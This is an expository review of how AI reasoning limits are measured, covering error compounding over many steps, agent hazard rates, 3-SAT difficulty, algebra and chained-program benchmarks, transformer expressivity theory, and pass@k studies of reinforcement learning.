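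A well-designed procedure can keep a model accurate over many steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint in which one wrong bit spoils the result, through a record 196 steps. The model made a chain of dependent tool calls, repeated its basic arithmetic operations and took the most common answer. The paper presents this as evidence against the pessimistic reading of $p^t$, but the formula doesn't rule out long runs. Even with a step accuracy *p* of 99%, about one attempt in seven would get through 196 steps, and taking the most common answer raises *p*.

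### A half-life for AI agents

The same reasoning applies to tasks without countable steps if there is another measure of length. METR, for instance, measures software tasks by how long they take people. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, after success up to that point, the hazard rate. If the rate is constant, success declines exponentially:

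$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The length for 99% should be about one-seventieth of the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20% at that length.

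In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard rate stays constant (*k* = 1), falls (*k* < 1), or rises (*k* > 1) over time. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

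The choice of curve matters most when someone needs high reliability. If an agent has a half-life of one hour, a constant rate gives a 99% success rate on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while a *k* of 0.6 reduces that limit to about 3 seconds. A different curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% success about twenty times higher. Ord considers such figures "deeply uncertain".

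However, a declining curve doesn't show that the hazard declines within each task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The agent seems much less likely to fail after the first hour, although its hazard rate is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks.

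Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between agents with the same overall success rate. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts will succeed twice in a row on the same task 25% of the time if every task is a coin toss, but 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that the hazard declines. In an older set of data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the result depended on which tasks were included. On only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

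These estimates also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiment with calculation chains shows that this can be false. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls faster with length, and this would be mistaken for a hazard that rises during the task. So we still don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

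### Whether execution is part of reasoning

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken execution failures for an inability to reason. *LEAD* (2026) also points to evidence that models often fail long puzzles because of execution errors, and argues that models need to split such tasks into parts to remain stable.

Shojaee and colleagues, however, count reliable execution as part of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues similarly define a reasoning task as involving both choosing the steps and carrying them out. By that standard, a model that cannot carry out 255 moves cannot do the reasoning task of solving the eight-disk puzzle, however well it knows the plan.

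Part of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, which no experiment will settle. But the two positions imply different patterns of error. If a model has a sound procedure and slips at random, its mistakes should vary between attempts. A majority vote at each step should then remove most of them, and restarting from a correct position should restore its accuracy. If the model is following a faulty procedure, it will repeat the same mistake, and a majority vote won't remove it.

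In Zhao's experiment, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of a short task when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct result of step 24. This supports the execution account, although the new task also had a shorter list of numbers and none of the model's previous reasoning.

Majority voting, however, suggests that the errors are not independent. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at every turn of the running sum, a Gemma 3 model without reasoning improved only marginally. A vote among many answers would have removed nearly all independent errors, so the model must often have given the same wrong answer. In a pilot test with Tower of Hanoi, Zhao also found that failures concentrated on one systematic error.

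The $p^t$ formula therefore describes the shape of these accuracy curves better than it explains the mistakes. A model can have a roughly steady error rate across many problems and still fail predictably on particular ones. Retrying the same step will not help much with such errors, and fixing them requires changing the procedure or the information the model works from.

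## Logic formulas, algebra and chained programs: several sources of difficulty in one task

In a running sum, only the number of steps makes the task harder. Most tasks can become harder in several ways, and the measured boundary depends on which one the experimenter changes. Raising a difficulty parameter can even make problems easier, most clearly in 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists have long used as a source of hard puzzles.

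### Random logic formulas

A 3-SAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them has to hold. The solver must find values that satisfy every clause, or report that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of variables grows.

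To generate random problems, researchers draw the clauses at random and vary the ratio of clauses to variables. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so a random assignment of values satisfies it with probability 7/8. With *n* variables and *m* clauses, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^n\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

A formula with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments. On average, about 71 of them satisfy it when it has 20 clauses (2 per variable), about 3 when it has 43 (4.3 per variable), and 0.02 when it has 80 (8 per variable).

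At low ratios, almost any sensible series of guesses leads to a solution. At high ratios, guesses lead to contradictions early, so a solver can quickly show that no solution exists. In between, solutions are rare or absent, and contradictions appear only deep in the search. In large random formulas, the chance that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around a ratio of 4.267, where the running time of standard solving programs also peaks.

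*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on about 5,000 such formulas, each with up to 10 variables and 110 clauses. In the main version, each variable was a dish and each clause was a person with likes and dislikes. The model had to choose which dishes to order so that at least one of each person's wishes was met, or return empty lists if this was impossible.

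The accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 was high at low ratios, fell to about 10% in the hard region, and recovered at high ratios. The hard region covers all ratios at which some formulas have a solution and others don't. It is fairly wide because the formulas are small. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also dropped there, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

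Input length can't explain this curve, because the models did better at a ratio of 11 than at 4.3, even though formulas with the same number of variables are more than twice as long at the higher ratio. But the recovery isn't good evidence of reasoning either. With ten variables and a ratio of 11, fewer than one formula in 2,000 has a solution, so a model that answers "no solution" to every long formula will almost always be right. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the models used a shortcut like this. They also found that formulas with more solutions were easier for every model except R1, much as Gemini did best on River Crossing puzzles with many valid solutions.

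The researchers used two easier kinds of formula as controls. Clauses in 2-SAT have only two conditions, and clauses in Horn-SAT have at most one condition of the form "A is true". Efficient methods solve both at any size. R1 was nearly perfect on both. The other models showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT, but on 2-SAT their accuracy dipped near a ratio of 1, where 2-SAT has its own transition, so a dip doesn't require an NP-complete problem. NP-completeness hardly matters at this size, since a computer can check all 1,024 assignments almost instantly. These models do worse in the hard region mainly because lucky guesses and rules of thumb stop working there.

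The paper concludes that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. In its written reasoning, R1 tried values, followed their consequences and backtracked from contradictions, which supports this conclusion. R1 also wrote more in the hard region, whereas reasoning models wrote less on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that were too hard for them. However, it sometimes overlooked a clause or stopped with part of the search unexplored. It could often tell that a formula had a solution without finding one, so its measured accuracy depends on whether the task is to find a solution or only to decide whether one exists.

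### A boundary on a curve that rises again

The usual rules for reading a boundary give misleading results on a curve like this. Suppose a model scores 95% at a ratio of 2, 10% at 4.3 and 90% at 9, and the threshold is 70%. If the boundary is the last level that passes, it is 9, the highest ratio tested, even though the model fails at 4.3. If the boundary is the last level before the first failure, it is 2. A second model that scores 65% at 4.3 and the same elsewhere gets the same two boundaries, although it is far better on the hard problems.

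A better design would keep the ratio near 4.3 and increase the number of variables, because difficulty then rises steadily. Hazra and colleagues stopped at ten variables, while conventional solvers can handle thousands. They also mainly report accuracy by ratio, so their results show which formulas are hard for the models but not how large a formula the models can solve.

Utsho and colleagues included logic formulas among their nine puzzles. All six of their models solved the first two levels and most failed from the third on, while GPT-5 Pro succeeded through the sixth. They mention that difficulty peaks near 4.26 clauses per variable, but they combine the numbers of variables and clauses into a single level and don't list the values. If clauses increased faster than variables, the higher levels could be past the peak and easier to answer correctly.

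### Nine kinds of algebraic difficulty

When a task has several sources of difficulty, an experimenter can vary one and hold the rest at their easiest values. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this for nine sources of difficulty in algebra. They tested seven models, ranging in size from Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) to Qwen3 235B (235 billion). They prompted the models to work step by step and put the answer on a marked last line.

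| What increases | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches | 2 to 200 | All models at 100% up to 12, all at zero from 30 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 to 8 | All at 100% up to 4; only Qwen3 235B solves any at 8 |
| Operations within each of two branches | 0 to 30 | Llama 3 8B at 17% with 3; all near zero from 12 |
| Dependent steps in a chain | 1 to 12 | GPT-4o Mini falls from 100% at 4 to zero at 5; all at zero by 12 |
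| Repeated identical terms | 5 to 300 | Claude 3.5 Haiku at 100% throughout; Llama 3 8B fails from 25 |
| Total length | 5 to 751 tokens | Uneven decline |
| Digits in numbers to multiply | 1 to 15 | All at zero with 15 |
| Type of operation | 12 types | No model below 75% |
| Number of ways to solve the problem | 8 problem types | No steady trend |

The table shows that "the boundary in algebra" means little unless we name the parameter. Llama 3 8B handled 12 parallel branches as well as any other model, but it was the first to fail when the branches became longer.

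The study's main finding concerns parallel branches. Each problem is a sum of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4, and each product is one branch. The researchers tested 12, 20, 25 and 30 branches, and report that every model collapsed between 20 and 30. Because the smallest and largest models failed in the same range, the researchers attribute the failure to a "hard architectural constraint". They argue that a model must hold all the products in memory before adding them, and that attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, provides no place to store them.

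### From a shared failure to the architecture

If seven models fail at the same point, the failures probably have a common cause, but architecture is only one of the things these models shared. They also had the same problems, system prompt and required answer format, and the same programs converted expressions and graded answers. Their training data probably overlapped heavily. The paper doesn't state the limit on output tokens, which may also have been the same for all seven.

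A more basic problem with the memory explanation is that adding 30 products doesn't require holding 30 values at once. A model can add each product to a running total as it goes, and it can also write the products down. The paper similarly claims that brackets nested to a depth of *d* require $2^d$ partial results, but in the expressions it used, a solver can start with the innermost bracket and carry a single value outwards. Qwen3 235B scored 67% at a depth of 7, which by the paper's count takes 128 partial results, well above a memory limit of 20 to 30.

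Results from other models also show that the limit is not general. In the running-sum experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 usually summed lists of more than 400 words correctly. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that essentially all large language models in use are based on transformers. If so, the transformer architecture cannot be the reason a model fails beyond 30 terms.

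Identical failure points are also inconsistent with a limit set by network size. Qwen3 235B has many more layers and attention heads than Llama 3 8B, so it should have failed later if the limit depended on the number of layers or heads.

Small errors at each step can't produce such a sudden drop either. If a model solves all 50 problems with 12 branches, its true accuracy on such problems is at least 94% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). With the same error rate per branch, it would still solve at least 86% of problems with 30 branches. The fall to zero in all seven models looks more like a cutoff.

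That cutoff could be an output limit. Working out 30 products on separate lines and then adding them one at a time takes several hundred tokens, so a limit of that size would cut off the answer at about this point, as a low limit did in Dai and Fan's counting test. But Qwen3 235B solved more than 40% of sums of 101 single-digit numbers, which counts against this explanation because those sums should take at least as much writing if the model adds the numbers one by one.

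The shared failure point may also be imprecise. The paper reports 50 problems per level, but scores of 17% and 67% are impossible with 50 problems, though possible with six. A score of zero on six problems is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, but zeros in all seven models and at every higher level are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also tested only two levels between 12 and 30, so models with quite different boundaries could appear to fail at the same level.

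As simple controls, the researchers could raise the output limit and count how many replies reach it, check whether the first error is in a product or in the addition, and tell the models to keep a running total. To test the effect of architecture, they would need to train models with different designs on the same data, for example with more layers or a different mechanism in place of attention. If the failure point changed with the design but not with the prompt or the token limit, the paper's conclusion would be much stronger.

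The study's counting test shows that a change of method can remove a limit. Most of the models failed to add long strings of identical numbers, which the paper attributes to how models represent repeated tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the repetition, multiplied instead, and was right every time with up to 300 terms.

### Chained programs

Some difficulty arises only when problems are combined. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, built tasks by linking existing programming problems, and used the number of linked problems as the difficulty parameter. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in four kinds of task:

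| Task | Model | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify running time | GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 63.8% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Judge whether two programs are equivalent | GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1% | 57.3% | 50.0% | 10.8% |
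| Complete a proof that a program is correct | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 0% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repair several bugs | GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | – |
| | Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | – |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | – |

In the running-time task, the model is given a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. It must choose which of seven classes, such as "linear" or "quadratic", describes how the total running time grows with the size of the input. If the first function turns *n* items into *n*² items, every later function has more to process, so one mistake about growth makes the rest of the analysis wrong.

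The two frontier models' accuracy declined moderately as the chain grew to ten functions, while Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when a second function was added. Random guessing among seven classes would score about 14%. The small model scored lower because almost all of its failures were timeouts, usually with no answer. Each run was limited to 4,096 tokens and 300 seconds, and Fang and colleagues say that chaining made the problem "too long to finish" for the small model. The boundary of one function therefore applies only to Qwen3.5-9B with this budget. Fang and colleagues report no test with a larger budget, so we don't know how many functions the model could analyse.

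The way the researchers selected the tasks also contributes to the drop. They kept a chain only if its overall class differed from that of its slowest function, because otherwise a model could answer correctly without considering how the functions interact. At two functions, 83% of the candidate chains passed this check, but at ten only 3.6% did. The ten-function tasks are therefore unusual programs. They are a good test of whether a model understands the interactions, but their scores don't show how the models would do on ordinary programs with ten functions.

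In the equivalence task, the overall score combines two very different accuracy curves, one for equivalent pairs of programs and one for non-equivalent pairs. At ten links, GPT-5.6-Sol recognised 98.8% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 45.8% of the equivalent ones. One difference is enough to show that two programs are not equivalent, whereas equivalence has to hold at every link. With a threshold of 70%, the model's boundary is at least ten links for non-equivalent pairs and below ten for equivalent pairs.

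On proof completion, both frontier models solved a good share of the tasks at three functions and none at ten. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the results don't show a gradual decline. The models had at most ten rounds of repairs and 80 minutes per task. All of GPT-5.6-Sol's failed proofs at two and three functions reached the tenth round, so the limit on repairs may have affected these scores too.

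The bug-repair results are the best evidence that combining problems adds difficulty of its own. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed every bug when given one at a time. If combining bugs only compounded the risk of failing on each one, as errors compound in a running sum, the model should also have fixed every set of three, but it fixed only 78.6% of those sets. The bugs in each task were in overlapping files, so one repair could interfere with another. The limits on turns, cost and time were also the same for three bugs as for one, and the study doesn't separate the effect of these limits from the effect of interference.

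Training also raised these scores. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at such tasks, which it made as an agent with tools. Its success rate rose from 38.9% to 56.3% on new equivalence tasks with three links, and from 7.4% to 12.5% for three bugs.

Researchers can also attribute a shared pattern of failure to architecture even when the models fail at very different points. Utsho and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level on most of their nine puzzles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models typically collapsed between the first and third on the harder kinds. They caution in their discussion that the results do not imply that models "stop reasoning" on hard problems, only that their reasoning becomes unreliable, and that other prompts might move the thresholds. Yet in their conclusion they attribute the failures to "fundamental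 limitations" and call the pattern "architecture-agnostic". The experiments support the cautious reading better, since every model received the same kind of prompt, without tools and with a fixed token budget.

The study defines a model's collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but its summary chart shows the highest level that the model solves reliably. For a model that scores 100%, 85%, 75% and 20% on four levels, accuracy falls most steeply between the third and fourth. If "reliably" means at least 90% accuracy, the highest level it solves reliably is the first.

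### What a proved limit looks like

Theorists have proved limits that do follow from the transformer architecture. A transformer processes its input in layers, each of which can combine information from all the tokens at once but needs the previous layer's output first. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out only about 100 stages in sequence before it produces a token, however long the input is. Some problems seem to need more stages as they get longer. For example, if someone repeatedly rearranges five cups, working out their final order apparently takes a number of stages that grows with the number of moves.

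Computer scientists describe this restriction with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length and some gates can take a majority vote among their inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes when the model first writes intermediate tokens. Each new token passes through all the layers again, so the written text adds further stages. For an input of length *n*, the results are:

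| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the input |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row allows a chain of about ten tokens and the third row about a thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether the shorter chain might help slightly, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) showed that the shorter chain does not take a transformer beyond TC⁰. The cup problem belongs in the third row. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), tracking rearrangements of five objects is widely believed to lie outside TC⁰,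 but a transformer can do it with a chain of thought proportional in length to the input.

These results support the kind of claim the algebra study makes about size. If the number of layers is fixed, making each layer wider doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰ unless the width grows faster than any power of the input length. This holds for any weights, so training can't change it. But the theorems don't apply to the problem in the algebra study. Adding up many small products is itself in TC⁰, because the products can be computed in parallel, so fixed depth doesn't rule it out, even without a chain of thought.

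The proofs assume that the number of bits in each calculation grows with the logarithm of the input length. The results on what transformers *can* do also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. Claims that a particular problem is out of reach usually depend on an unproved conjecture as well. Kolaitis and Sengupta write in their August 2026 survey of the field that nobody knows whether TC⁰ differs from the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. If the two were the same, the first and last rows of the table would describe the same problems.

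The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Even if all their assumptions hold, they don't predict the length at which a particular model will begin to fail, whether that is 30 branches, eight disks or ten variables. For any one length, a large enough transformer can solve the problem. The theorems also concern solving every input correctly, while an accuracy curve shows an average. A model could solve 95% of the problems at some length even if no transformer of its depth could solve all of them at every length.

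The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but do not show that training will find them. A model with a long chain of thought should in principle be able to solve 2-SAT at any size, yet four of the five models that Hazra and colleagues tested had trouble with problems of ten variables or fewer. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate the formal results to the behaviour of trained models.

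The theory predicts that on problems that need many sequential steps, a model will gain from a chain of thought that grows with the input, while a few extra tokens will make little difference. In the 3-SAT study, R1's output grew with the length of the input and the other models' output hardly did, which fits this prediction. But R1 was also trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from the longer chain. A better test would give one model different token allowances on the same formulas and measure how its accuracy changes as the formulas grow.

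## Mathematics problems sampled many times: the boundary as what a model can ever solve

Researchers who study how training changes a model use "reasoning boundary" to mean the set of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, rather than the difficulty at which its accuracy falls below a threshold. Measuring this set requires only a collection of problems and a way to check the answers, with no difficulty scale.

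### One attempt or 256

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail in one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so experimenters collect *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are right. The standard estimate is

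$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* answers from the *n* that contain no right answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right and *k* is 3. Of the 120 possible selections, 56 contain no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the measured accuracy of 20% into the first formula gives 49%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimate is unbiased. Experimenters average the estimates over all problems. When *k* equals *n*, the result is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

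The ranking of two models can reverse as *k* grows. Suppose model A solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, while model B solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. B's average over the two problems is higher with one attempt at each (45% to 1%), but A's is higher with 256 attempts (92% to 50%).

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) relates pass@*k* to the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given success rate. Pass@*k* is a weighted average of these shares across all minimum success rates, and the weight moves towards very low minimums as *k* grows. At *k* = 256, 90% of the weight is on minimums below 0.9%. Pass@256 can therefore count a problem as solved when the model's success rate on it is far below the 90% or 10% thresholds of the reasoning boundary framework.

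### Base models overtake trained ones

Many reasoning models get their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that passed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

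They compared trained models with their base models, the same models before this training. Most came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. For mathematics, they sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem at temperature 0.6, without worked examples in the prompt. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, *k*, grew and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

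The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model solved at least once fell by about 43. Pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3% even on the problems used for training. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do.

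They also trained the same base model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, with less uniform results. At *k* = 256, three of the six trained models scored above the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set, but never by more than 1.2 points. The evidence that this training added little is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always shrinks the boundary. The shrinkage is clearest in the longer runs.

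*RBF++* found that reinforcement learning had raised DeepSeek-R1's 10% boundary about a hundredfold. This need not conflict with the result above, because a model can go from solving a problem 1% of the time to solving it 30% of the time without any change in which problems it solves at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### Lucky answers

When *k* is large, a model can also solve problems by luck. AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 problems per paper, is a common test in these studies, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks numbers at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each guess. It would solve about 23% of the problems at least once with 256 attempts at each, and 64% with 1,024.

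On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME curves. If the counts of solved problems come from those same attempts, random guessing would solve about 19 problems on average.

Models don't pick numbers evenly, so they may guess correctly more or less often than this. But base models probably benefit more from luck, because their answers vary more. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 answers per question and found that training made the final answers less varied in every model and benchmark they compared. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has fewer chances to be right by accident. Some of the base models' lead at large *k* could therefore arise without sound reasoning.

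Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without a chain of thought, and the curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. They also read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest of these problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. This shows that the base model can solve some very hard problems by sound reasoning, but a difference of one problem doesn't show that it can solve more of them than the trained model.

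The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed there too. In a published list covering about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, in up to 1,024 attempts. When only the answer had to be right, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k*. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model had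 no advantage. The researchers attribute the Minerva result to training data that contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

People could not check so many solutions, so another language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each solution several times. At large *k*, even a low error rate matters. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning 50 times and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. Wrongly accepting solutions would usually help the base model, so it can't explain the trained model's lead. Wrongly rejecting them could explain it, if the judge rejects sound solutions that skip steps and base models write more of them. Wen and colleagues applied lenient, majority and strict rules to the judge's repeated verdicts and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which makes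 this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They also prove that rewarding right answers should favour sound reasoning, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. Sound solutions then earn more than the average reward, so training makes them more likely. But training can only reinforce sound solutions if the model already produces some. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the base model sets the limit.

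### Failing every attempt

A model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed in all *k* attempts. Its true success rate could be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures, or one in 5,500 after 16,384 failures (one-sided 95% bounds).

More attempts lower this bound but never bring it to zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so it gives some probability to every correct solution that fits within the output limit. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually solve every problem that has such a solution. We can therefore distinguish between models by what they can "ever" solve only if we limit the number of attempts, and the experimenter chooses that limit.

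Some sampling settings make certain answers impossible. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose there are two possible tokens at some step and, at the temperature used, training lowers the probability of the rarer one from 6% to 4%. The 95% rule then excludes that token and every solution that depends on it, so the loss comes partly from the sampling rule.

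The number of attempts matters most when a study claims that training has enabled a model to solve new problems. The best-known such claim comes from ProRL, a 2025 project. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped too soon for the model to explore.

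Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, tested two versions of the ProRL model on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved, more than three times as many. On some kinds of puzzle, such as graph colouring, the first version kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts. So longer training does seem to have brought some new problems within reach, despite the larger number lost.

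Chance produces some gains and losses of this kind even without training. On a problem with a true success rate of 0.3%, a model has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. But some of the 48 gains may be problems that the base model would have solved in another run.

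The AIME results show that such scores can mean very little. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024, and the first ProRL model solved 25. A program that guessed integers from 0 to 999 at random would almost certainly have solved all 30 with the same number of attempts.

### How training loses problems

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to how rarely the model answers hard problems correctly during training. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will have no right answer in 92% of such groups. Updates from easier problems change the same network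 and make its answers less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it can't fully explain the measured losses. Most of them are on test problems, which the model never attempts during training, so they must come from updates made on other problems. Repeated passes over the training problems also make rare solutions more likely to be found. If nothing else changed, a solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt would have an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 20 passes of eight attempts.

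Zhou's measurements are hard to rely on. The study reports that, on average, training lost 654 problems among those the base model rarely solved, but only 201 among all problems. This is impossible if the two figures count the same thing, because the rarely solved problems are a subset of all problems. For one of the study's three training runs, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores on both benchmarks also match, to the first decimal place, those Yue and colleagues published for their own model, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the runs were separate.

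Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested a related idea more directly. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%, so more training on it can raise accuracy but hardly pass@256. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

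They then trained the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. Their algorithm, unlike GRPO, penalises each wrong answer even when the whole group is wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

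The researchers turned this into a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but by at most 0.4 points on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to shrink the boundary, but weaker evidence that it extends it.

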